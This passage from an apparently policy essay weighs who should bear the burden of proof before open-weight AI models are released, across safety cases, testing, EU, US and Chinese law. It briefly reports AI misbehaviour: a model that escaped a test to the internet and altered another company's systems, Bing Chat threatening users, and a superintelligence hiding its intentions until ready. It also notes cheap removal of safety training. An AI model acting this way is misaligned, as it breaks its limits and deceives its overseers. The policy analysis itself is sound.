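In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a more practical case for waiting. He expects governments to neglect a threat until the first serious incident and then react strongly. He therefore argues that campaigners should use their political influence to seek advance action only where reacting after the first incident would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think it is true of hacking, because he expects governments to act long before criminals could bring down the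 internet.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably provide a warning. He concedes that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so the first one might not be small. His argument also concerns political tactics more than evidence. It depends on governments being able to act effectively after a warning, but a ban at that point would stop new releases without removing models people had already downloaded.

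### General-purpose technologies

Brooks observes that nobody would accept restrictions on groceries, electricity or the web without specific and compelling evidence of harm. He accepts controls on technologies designed for crime or with no other plausible use, and notes that governments already control exports of software for breaking into computers. Open-weight language models don't fit either description, because most people use them for ordinary work.

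However, governments regulate many useful technologies without banning them. Bommasani and colleagues cite building codes, seat belts and pesticide rules as regulations that supported both innovation and public trust. Brooks himself praises fire codes. The fact that nobody bans electricity is therefore a good argument against banning open models, but not against requiring safety tests.

The web supports Brooks's argument less clearly than he suggests. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show what can happen when policymakers wait. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and experts were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. By the time governments paid more attention, the weaknesses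 were hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that security should have been part of the early design, not that the public should have been kept off the internet, which would have sacrificed most of its value.

A restriction may also be able to target a dangerous ability without limiting the rest of the technology. For example, a developer could remove certain biological material from the training data and publish a model that remained useful for most purposes. This is harder in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. The July signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that biology may favour the attacker, and that tests before release should settle such questions.

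### Delay and control of the evidence

Companies have often asked for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues describe this tactic in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They also invite readers to guess whether some quotations come from those disputes or from the one over AI. One example is "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence," which a cancer doctor said to Congress about tobacco in 1965.

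The resemblance shows that a reasonable-sounding demand for more evidence can serve as a delaying tactic, but not that the demand is wrong in the case of AI. According to Bommasani and colleagues, researchers had strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research while publicly stressing doubt. By contrast, much of the evidence about AI-assisted attacks may not exist yet. Casper and colleagues also chose disputes in which the warnings proved correct, so their examples cannot show how often a request for more evidence is justified.

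The tobacco case is more useful as a warning about who holds the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues note that leading AI developers know more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks. Developers do not always share what they learn. Casper and colleagues write that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. They add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put safety concerns in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

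A government that must prove a model dangerous may depend for evidence on a company that benefits if the proof never appears. Releasing the weights lets outside researchers test the model as thoroughly as they like, but by then it is too late to keep the model private.

### A duty to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues address this problem by separating two kinds of regulation. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do, while *process regulation* governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule can produce the missing evidence.

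They list 15 measures of this kind. Developers might have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, and report serious incidents. Governments could also protect employees who reveal violations. Governments could adopt any of these measures without assuming that a particular danger is real.

Supporters of release accept much of this. Brooks would let governments require developers to undergo independent evaluation before release, share the findings with public institutes, and document why they decided to publish. He sees "few compelling public-interest objections" to such duties. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar policy of "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they know and outsiders check it.

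Some developers may fear that the information will lead to tougher rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that officials would then be acting on evidence, which is what critics of early regulation say they want. A more serious problem is that some process rules would in effect ban open models. One of the 15 measures would require developers to monitor how people use their systems and report on it regularly. A company that hosts its model can do this, but a developer that has published the weights cannot see most of what people do with them. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that open developers may be unable to meet such duties. A workable rule would require what an open developer can provide, chiefly tests before publication and reports of any incidents it learns about.

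With that adjustment, the releaser can bear the burden of production while the restrictor bears the burden of persuasion, as with self-defence in a criminal trial. The developer would test the model and disclose the results, and the government would have to justify any restriction. This works only if failing to test has a consequence, such as a delay to publication until the results are in. The presumption in favour of release would then cover only models that someone had adequately tested. Without such a consequence, a developer would do best to learn as little as possible, like the chemical companies that submitted little safety data under the 1976 law.

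Under this arrangement a developer could still publish a model if the tests were inconclusive. People who want releasers to prove safety would object to this. But the restrictor's burden need not be as heavy as Casado or the July signatories suggest. None of the four premises shows that a government must wait for an attack or prove that one is likely. When the possible harm is large enough, good evidence of a small added chance of that harm can meet the burden, as it could under the Benzene decision.

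## The argument that releasers must show low risk

Many researchers, and some people in AI companies, would put the burden on the developer. Before publishing a powerful model's weights, a company would have to show that the risk was low. If its evidence was inconclusive, the weights would stay private. Supporters of this rule point out that the developer knows the model best and can test it most cheaply, while other people would suffer most of the harm if the model is dangerous. They add that the nuclear and aviation industries already work this way, and that nobody can undo a mistaken release.

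### Why the burden might fall on the releaser

Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that some of this know-how would be hard to pass on even if a law required it. Judge Weeramantry made a similar argument in a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, when New Zealand challenged French nuclear tests. He wrote that whoever creates a danger may hold most of the information about it, so it is logical to make them prove their activity safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, applies this reasoning to AI developers but concedes that it lacks wide support in international law. In 2010, the court declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof.

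The developer's greater knowledge of the model is a good reason to make the developer produce evidence, but a weaker reason to decide against the developer when the evidence is inconclusive, since by then everyone may have seen the same test results. This advantage also covers only the model, and intelligence agencies may know far more about who would misuse it.

A more direct reason to make releasers show low risk is that much of the harm would fall on other people. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 2 and a possible harm of 100, restriction was better above a 2 percent probability of danger. Suppose the developer would receive half the benefit and bear 5 units of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it considered only its own interests, it would publish unless the probability of danger exceeded 1/5, or 20 percent. A developer that gives its model away might receive only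 0.1 units of the benefit, so its threshold would be 0.1/5, or 2 percent, the same as society's. Developers' interests do not always make them reckless, but outsiders cannot assume that developers' interests match their own.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) draws on industries in which manufacturers must show that risks are acceptably low. The designer of an American nuclear reactor must show that the reactor would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Even makers of infant cribs often have to supply evidence of safety.

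This comparison assumes that AI models belong with reactors rather than with textbooks or ordinary software, which people may publish without proving them safe. That may be true of a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, but not of most models on Hugging Face. Proponents therefore need a way to identify the powerful models before applying the burden. Reactors also fail through physical processes that engineers can list and measure, whereas the harm from a model depends on what people decide to do with it.

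Unlike a carmaker with a faulty car, a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. This strengthens the other reasons for requiring releasers to show low risk. It is also a separate reason to wait when better evidence is coming.

### Safety cases

A developer could try to meet its burden with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and British regulators now also require them for petrochemical plants and railways. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. The developer must explain why its test results show that the system is safe enough, not just hand over the results.

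Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that a developer plans to offer through its own service. The developer aims to show that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, citing experts' views on which abilities matter, its own test results, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how much people could improve the model after release. The argument holds only if the developer monitors users and prepares a new safety case once improvements to the model exceed a stated margin.

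The developer of an open-weight model could not use this safety case as it stands. The developer would have no way to monitor users, and a new safety case showing that the model had become too dangerous would be little help once the weights were on the internet. The original safety case would have to cover whatever people might do with the weights for as long as anyone kept a copy.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, contend that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the practice behind it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one step in showing this. Safety cases for AI tend to come after training and to rest on testers having found nothing wrong. They warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality. By their reasoning, a developer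 that removed hazardous material from the training data would have a stronger case than one that only reported reassuring test scores. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though most practitioners believe they do.

### The rule-out standard

A *rule-out standard* requires a developer to show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability, so doubt counts against release. Anthropic applied this kind of standard to one of its closed models in May 2025, but when it could not rule out the ability, it strengthened the model's safeguards instead of withholding it.

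Anthropic's voluntary safety policy required stronger protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that the policy also required them if the company had not yet established that a model was far enough below that threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently from any other model they had examined. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the company "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections, although it had not determined that Opus 4 required them. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come close to the threshold.

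Anthropic added classifiers to block answers that would help with biological weapons and strengthened its defences against theft of the weights. It could then release Opus 4 to its customers, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

An open release would not have allowed this compromise, because users could leave out the classifiers, and the security measures exist to keep outsiders from getting the weights, which an open developer publishes. In practice, a developer planning an open release would have to keep the weights private if it could not rule out the ability.

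A strict rule-out standard can also block harmless models, because ruling out a risk takes a lot of data. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with a model and another 100 without it, and 20 succeed in each group. The best estimate of uplift is zero, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −11 to +11 percentage points, so the study cannot rule out an uplift of ten points. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 490 people in each group.

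In February 2026, Anthropic described a similar difficulty, a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge (Anthropic, 2026). The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported also produced ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

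Anthropic kept its safeguards but rewrote the policy. The original version committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, partly because a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections. A rule-out standard is therefore hard to sustain, even for a company that chose it and can add safeguards when in doubt.

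### Mandatory tests for open and closed models

On 27 July 2026, three days after the industry's open letter, Amodei published a post on Anthropic's website denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

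Amodei proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, undergo mandatory testing before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that whether open models pose more risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

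This proposal assigns the burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion open. Amodei did not specify what test result should stop a release, or what should happen to an open model whose tests were as inconclusive as those of Opus 4. A government could adopt his proposal and still allow release by default, or combine it with a rule-out standard that kept many of the best open models private.

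MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, goes further and wants the government to review open models as it does closed ones, and to ban any that fail. One of his examples is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that a decision to publish the weights is no reason to skip the tests.

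Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that users can remove them from closed models too, for example through the fine-tuning services that some companies offer. This understates the difference. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a company hosting a model can detect such an attempt and cut off the customer. A better answer is to test what the model can do without its safeguards, because if it cannot help with an attack even then, it does not matter whether users can remove them.

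Critics also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban. MacCarthy replies that American law can reach the websites and cloud companies that most users depend on. He accepts that it cannot easily reach facilities abroad and that the United States would therefore need China's cooperation. He suggests requiring every model to meet American safety rules before its developer can offer it in the American market, which would give China a reason to negotiate.

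### Release in tiers

Developers can give some people access to a model without publishing it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose in *Beyond the Binary* that developers open a model only as far as they have demonstrated its safety. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could apply to download it, much as they now apply for medical records from UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Some models might be too dangerous to share in any of these ways.

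Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and testing methods, which each developer now sets for itself. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run more tests, then released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

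A tiered system still needs a default for models that nobody has adequately tested. Toh and Jain would allow regulators to put such a model in the next stricter tier until the developer supplies the evidence. This gives the developer a reason to test, and a developer without the evidence can face a narrower release instead of a complete ban.

Verified downloads are the least secure tier, because a single recipient can make the weights public. Meta restricted its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Controlled environments avoid this problem but prevent researchers from running the model on their own machines.

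A staged release can also simply delay full publication. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, says that Zhipu first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely as a service, and published the weights last. The delay gave defenders time and produced more evidence, but it could reduce the risk of the final step only if Zhipu was willing to withhold the weights when that evidence was unfavourable.

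### Proving a negative

No developer can prove that nobody will ever use a model to cause harm, so supporters of placing the burden of proof on developers say they should have to prove something narrower. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to argue that a model lacks the abilities that would make it dangerous in cyberattacks. A developer can support this claim by showing that the model fails at a step an attacker cannot avoid.

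It is harder to show that a risk is below a numerical limit. Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the risk of a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. By testing alone, a developer would need about 300,000 independent attempts with no occurrences to show, with 95 percent confidence, that something happens less than once in 100,000 attempts. The attempts would also have to resemble those of real attackers. Nuclear engineers can calculate the probability of rare failures from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable method. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a ban on training powerful models without proof of safety, but says that AI experts do not know how to provide such proof in practice.

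Narrow claims about specific threats therefore answer the objection for many models, though they don't cover threats nobody has thought of. They work less well for the most capable models, which may succeed at every task meant to show what they cannot do. Requiring releasers to show low risk would then amount to banning the release of those models until testing improves. Some supporters would accept that result, but they should defend it as a ban rather than as a documentation requirement.

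### Small developers

A university or a new company may not be able to afford a safety case. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and academia. Buhl and colleagues note that only a handful of companies could afford to develop the most advanced models in 2024, so few would have had to comply. They add that standard templates could reduce the cost.

Small companies that use open models could still suffer. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, warned that a ban on open models would be an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). A strict default would do some of the same damage if it kept many useful models private.

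The effect of an exemption depends on how the law defines "less capable". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. By that measure, a model that could help someone make a pathogen would qualify for lighter checks once closed models had improved enough. An exemption for models that lack specific dangerous abilities avoids this problem, but someone must first test for those abilities. Toh and Jain suggest using the computing power used in training as a rough first screen, and warn that it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train models more efficiently.

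### Modified copies

The developer of an open-weight model cannot inspect every version that other people make. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Toh and Jain conclude that tests of the original model provide little evidence about modified versions. Taken literally, this conclusion would make the developer's burden impossible to meet, since no test of the original could be enough.

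A fairer rule would hold developers responsible for changes they can foresee, including the removal of safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would allow unrestricted release only if the risk remained acceptable after people had removed the safeguards or fine-tuned the model for harm. Developers can make and test such versions before release.

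Blaming the original developer is less reasonable when someone else later adds dangerous knowledge from their own laboratory. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that each organisation take responsibility for the risks it is much better placed than others to assess and manage. That would make the person who added the knowledge responsible for it. This divides the blame sensibly but offers little protection if that person is anonymous, so a developer's safety case should still estimate how much dangerous knowledge a well-funded group could add.

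### Rules that favour closed companies

Anthropic would benefit if rules kept open competitors off the market. Amodei answered this charge in July, saying that he had never aimed to protect American AI companies from competition and that the tests he wanted would apply to his own models. In September he asked governments to require every leading developer to accept outside evaluators in its offices, as Anthropic had promised to do. He appealed to Congress again around the start of December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the appeal met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

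Identical tests would still favour closed companies, because only they can respond to inconclusive results as Anthropic did with Opus 4. That advantage partly reflects a real difference in risk. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, but it does not make them false. The framework that Zhipu helped write also recommends stricter capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, although Zhipu has the opposite interest.

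In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposes to remove the closed companies' advantage by requiring them to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He expects this to slow AI development. The requirement would also make every public release irreversible, including releases of models that companies now offer only with safeguards.

A less drastic remedy is to keep the companies from writing the rules or judging the results. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Safety cases make this separation harder, because reviewing them takes judgement, which leaves room for favouritism. Buhl and colleagues also warn that regulators may come to depend on the industry for expertise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025),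 which would also put the burden on developers, therefore calls on governments to build their own capacity to check developers' claims.

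## How laws and bills divide the burden

Most laws that apply to open-weight models put a burden of production on the developer and a burden of persuasion on the government. No general rule in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to convince an official that a model is safe before publishing its weights. Several American bills would make it easier or harder to stop a release, mainly by changing who decides and whether the model stays available during a dispute.

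### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and classes the model as posing a *systemic risk*. The developer can try to rebut this presumption.

The presumption is easy to apply but can miss a capable model. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests.

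A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not convinced, the classification stands, so the developer bears both burdens on this question and loses if there is doubt. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but then it has to make the case itself.

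The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer of an open model that trails the best closed ones can therefore argue in rebuttal that its model doesn't meet this definition, though such a model may still be unsafe.

Classification imposes duties on the developer but does not require it to wait for approval before release. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can order further safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. At that stage the Commission has to justify its action, but a recall would come too late for weights that have already been published.

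The EU AI Act gives developers of open models a limited exemption. They need not prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. The licence must also be open, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or impose extra terms on companies with many users. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

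A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Its signatories promise to put a systemic-risk model on the market only after judging the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. This promise comes closest to the rule that releasers must show low risk, but each company sets its own criteria and judges its own evidence. For open models, the Code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users, according to Özcan and colleagues. OpenAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes the Code and the Commission's guidelines as non-binding but the most authoritative reading of the law until a court rules.

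The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The main delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 was to the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, not to these duties.

### American law and the voluntary review

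California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the law gives it no power to block a model's release because of worrying test results. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said the bill would formalise practices many leading companies already followed.

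SB 53 creates a burden of production without a burden of persuasion. A developer could report that its tests were inconclusive, publish the weights the same day and still comply with the law.

The federal government's voluntary review of advanced models reportedly does not impose even a burden of production for open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for American companies' open-weight models. MacCarthy thinks it also covers Chinese ones. The government has not published the framework, so the exemption's scope is uncertain. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese models. If the reports are right, a company can avoid the review by releasing a model's weights openly, which it cannot undo.

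MacCarthy also calls the review "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate may face export controls. Anthropic had already faced them on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The Cato Institute objected that the administration had given no public explanation.

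A licence requirement reverses the usual default, because the exporter must wait for government approval. In this case the government restricted two closed models without first having to prove anything in court.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported an effort to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

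The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It considers safeguards adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the probability and size of each. This is essentially the comparison of *B* with *pH* set out earlier, but the bill gives no method for estimating either one.

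The bill also lets a developer disregard the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than in an AI model. A developer therefore cannot discount a new model's risk because earlier open models give similar answers. But another clause counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from any downloadable model is publicly available. The bill would be clearer if both clauses treated existing models the same way.

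Every developer of a covered model would have to publish its risk assessments by the time it releases the model. Publishing the weights of a model that the developer already hosts could require a new report. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed evaluator, who would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. A smaller company could publish a very powerful open model without hiring an evaluator.

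The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. There the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
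3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

The government bears the burden of persuasion here, but the standard may be low. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but in federal contracting rules the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than a preponderance of the evidence. As in the Benzene decision, the government has to show that there is a risk but does not have to show that the harm is likely. A federal court could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so a judge who would have decided differently might still have to uphold it.

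This procedure suits hosted models better than open ones. A developer could publish its test results and the weights together, so officials might not see the results until it was too late to act. Evaluations every six months could miss a release altogether. Requiring the report some weeks before the weights come out would give the Secretary time to use the power.

The computing threshold is another weakness. Officials could raise it, but they could not lower it as training becomes more efficient. The emergency power would not cover a developer whose models all fell below the threshold, whatever those models could do.

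### Anthropic's draft and other bills

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and the two bills differ mainly in who decides.

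Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case, even if an independent evaluator had already found a problem. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. If tests suggested a 5 percent chance that a model could help cause a catastrophe, and experts disagreed about the figure, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend the model, and a court would ask whether the decision was reasonable. The Anthropic draft would require the department to persuade a judge before any restriction took effect.

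The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission matters less because the court must already find a risk of catastrophe. But in a borderline case, the only harms the judge would be explicitly told to weigh are those of blocking the model.

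Hashim adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Companies could therefore choose a lenient evaluator, and the government would have to rely on that evaluator's evidence or gather its own. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

In June, Anthropic had proposed a broader power that would let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). The draft's requirement that the risk be imminent is a particular problem for open weights, because someone might misuse a model a year after its release. If a court required signs of an approaching attack, the government would usually lose before publication, when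 it could still block the model. After a backlash from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company has promised to rewrite the wording that overrides state laws.

Hashim sees Anthropic's draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government, and the June export order makes that fear understandable. There is also a constitutional reason to involve a judge early. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected, instead of leaving the exhibitor to sue. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. Anthropic's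 draft comes closer to the *Freedman* procedure than the FRONTIER Act does. A law could address the constitutional concern without adopting the rest of the draft, for instance by allowing a short suspension while a court hears the government's case.

Other bills go further. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on one that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Such a ban largely replaces the argument about a model's risks and benefits with one about whether it has a forbidden trait.

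Congress is also considering a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The government would then produce evidence about foreign models without restricting them.

### China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules cover services based on both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues note that the rules focus on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules suit public chatbots better than model weights that someone downloads and runs abroad.

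Chinese leaders have endorsed openness without promising to allow every release. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not decided how to balance these aims. It could use legal or other means to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

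That inference does not show how much evidence officials would need to block a model. Webster doubts that fear of political dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely, and considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible cause. Open releases also bring China influence and customers, which officials may weigh against the danger. For now, the default is release unless officials object, and developers have no published standard for predicting when officials will object.

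When the evidence is inconclusive, most of these instruments leave an open model available:

| Instrument | Who produces evidence | Who must persuade whom | In doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: classification above 10^25 operations | Developer | Developer must convince the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk | Stricter duties apply |
| EU AI Act: restriction | Developer and Commission | Commission must justify its action | Model stays available |
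| SB 53 | Developer | Nobody | Developer may publish |
| Federal voluntary review | Developers of certain closed models | No published standard | Open models reportedly skip the review |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer; licensed evaluator for the largest companies | Secretary must show adequate evidence of imminent catastrophic risk | Short suspension possible, then the order lapses |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer and self-certified evaluator | Commerce Department must convince a federal court | Model stays available |
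| Chinese rules | Provider of a public service | No published standard for releasing weights | Developer may publish unless officials object |
| US export licence | Exporter | Exporter must convince the Commerce Department | No export |

### Where export controls can reach

The export licence is the strictest default in the table, but it works only before publication, while the developer still controls the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone with a copy can pass them on, and American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public.

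The Biden administration accepted this limit in January 2025, when it issued a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. The rule excluded published weights, as *The open-weight paradox* points out. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so it did not test whether controls on weights work.

Just Security argues that a licence requirement for open models would force developers to verify their users, which would destroy open access and probably harm American innovation while doing little about foreign risks. Export controls also do little about misuse inside the United States, and an American licence has little effect on a Chinese company's model sent from Beijing to Berlin.

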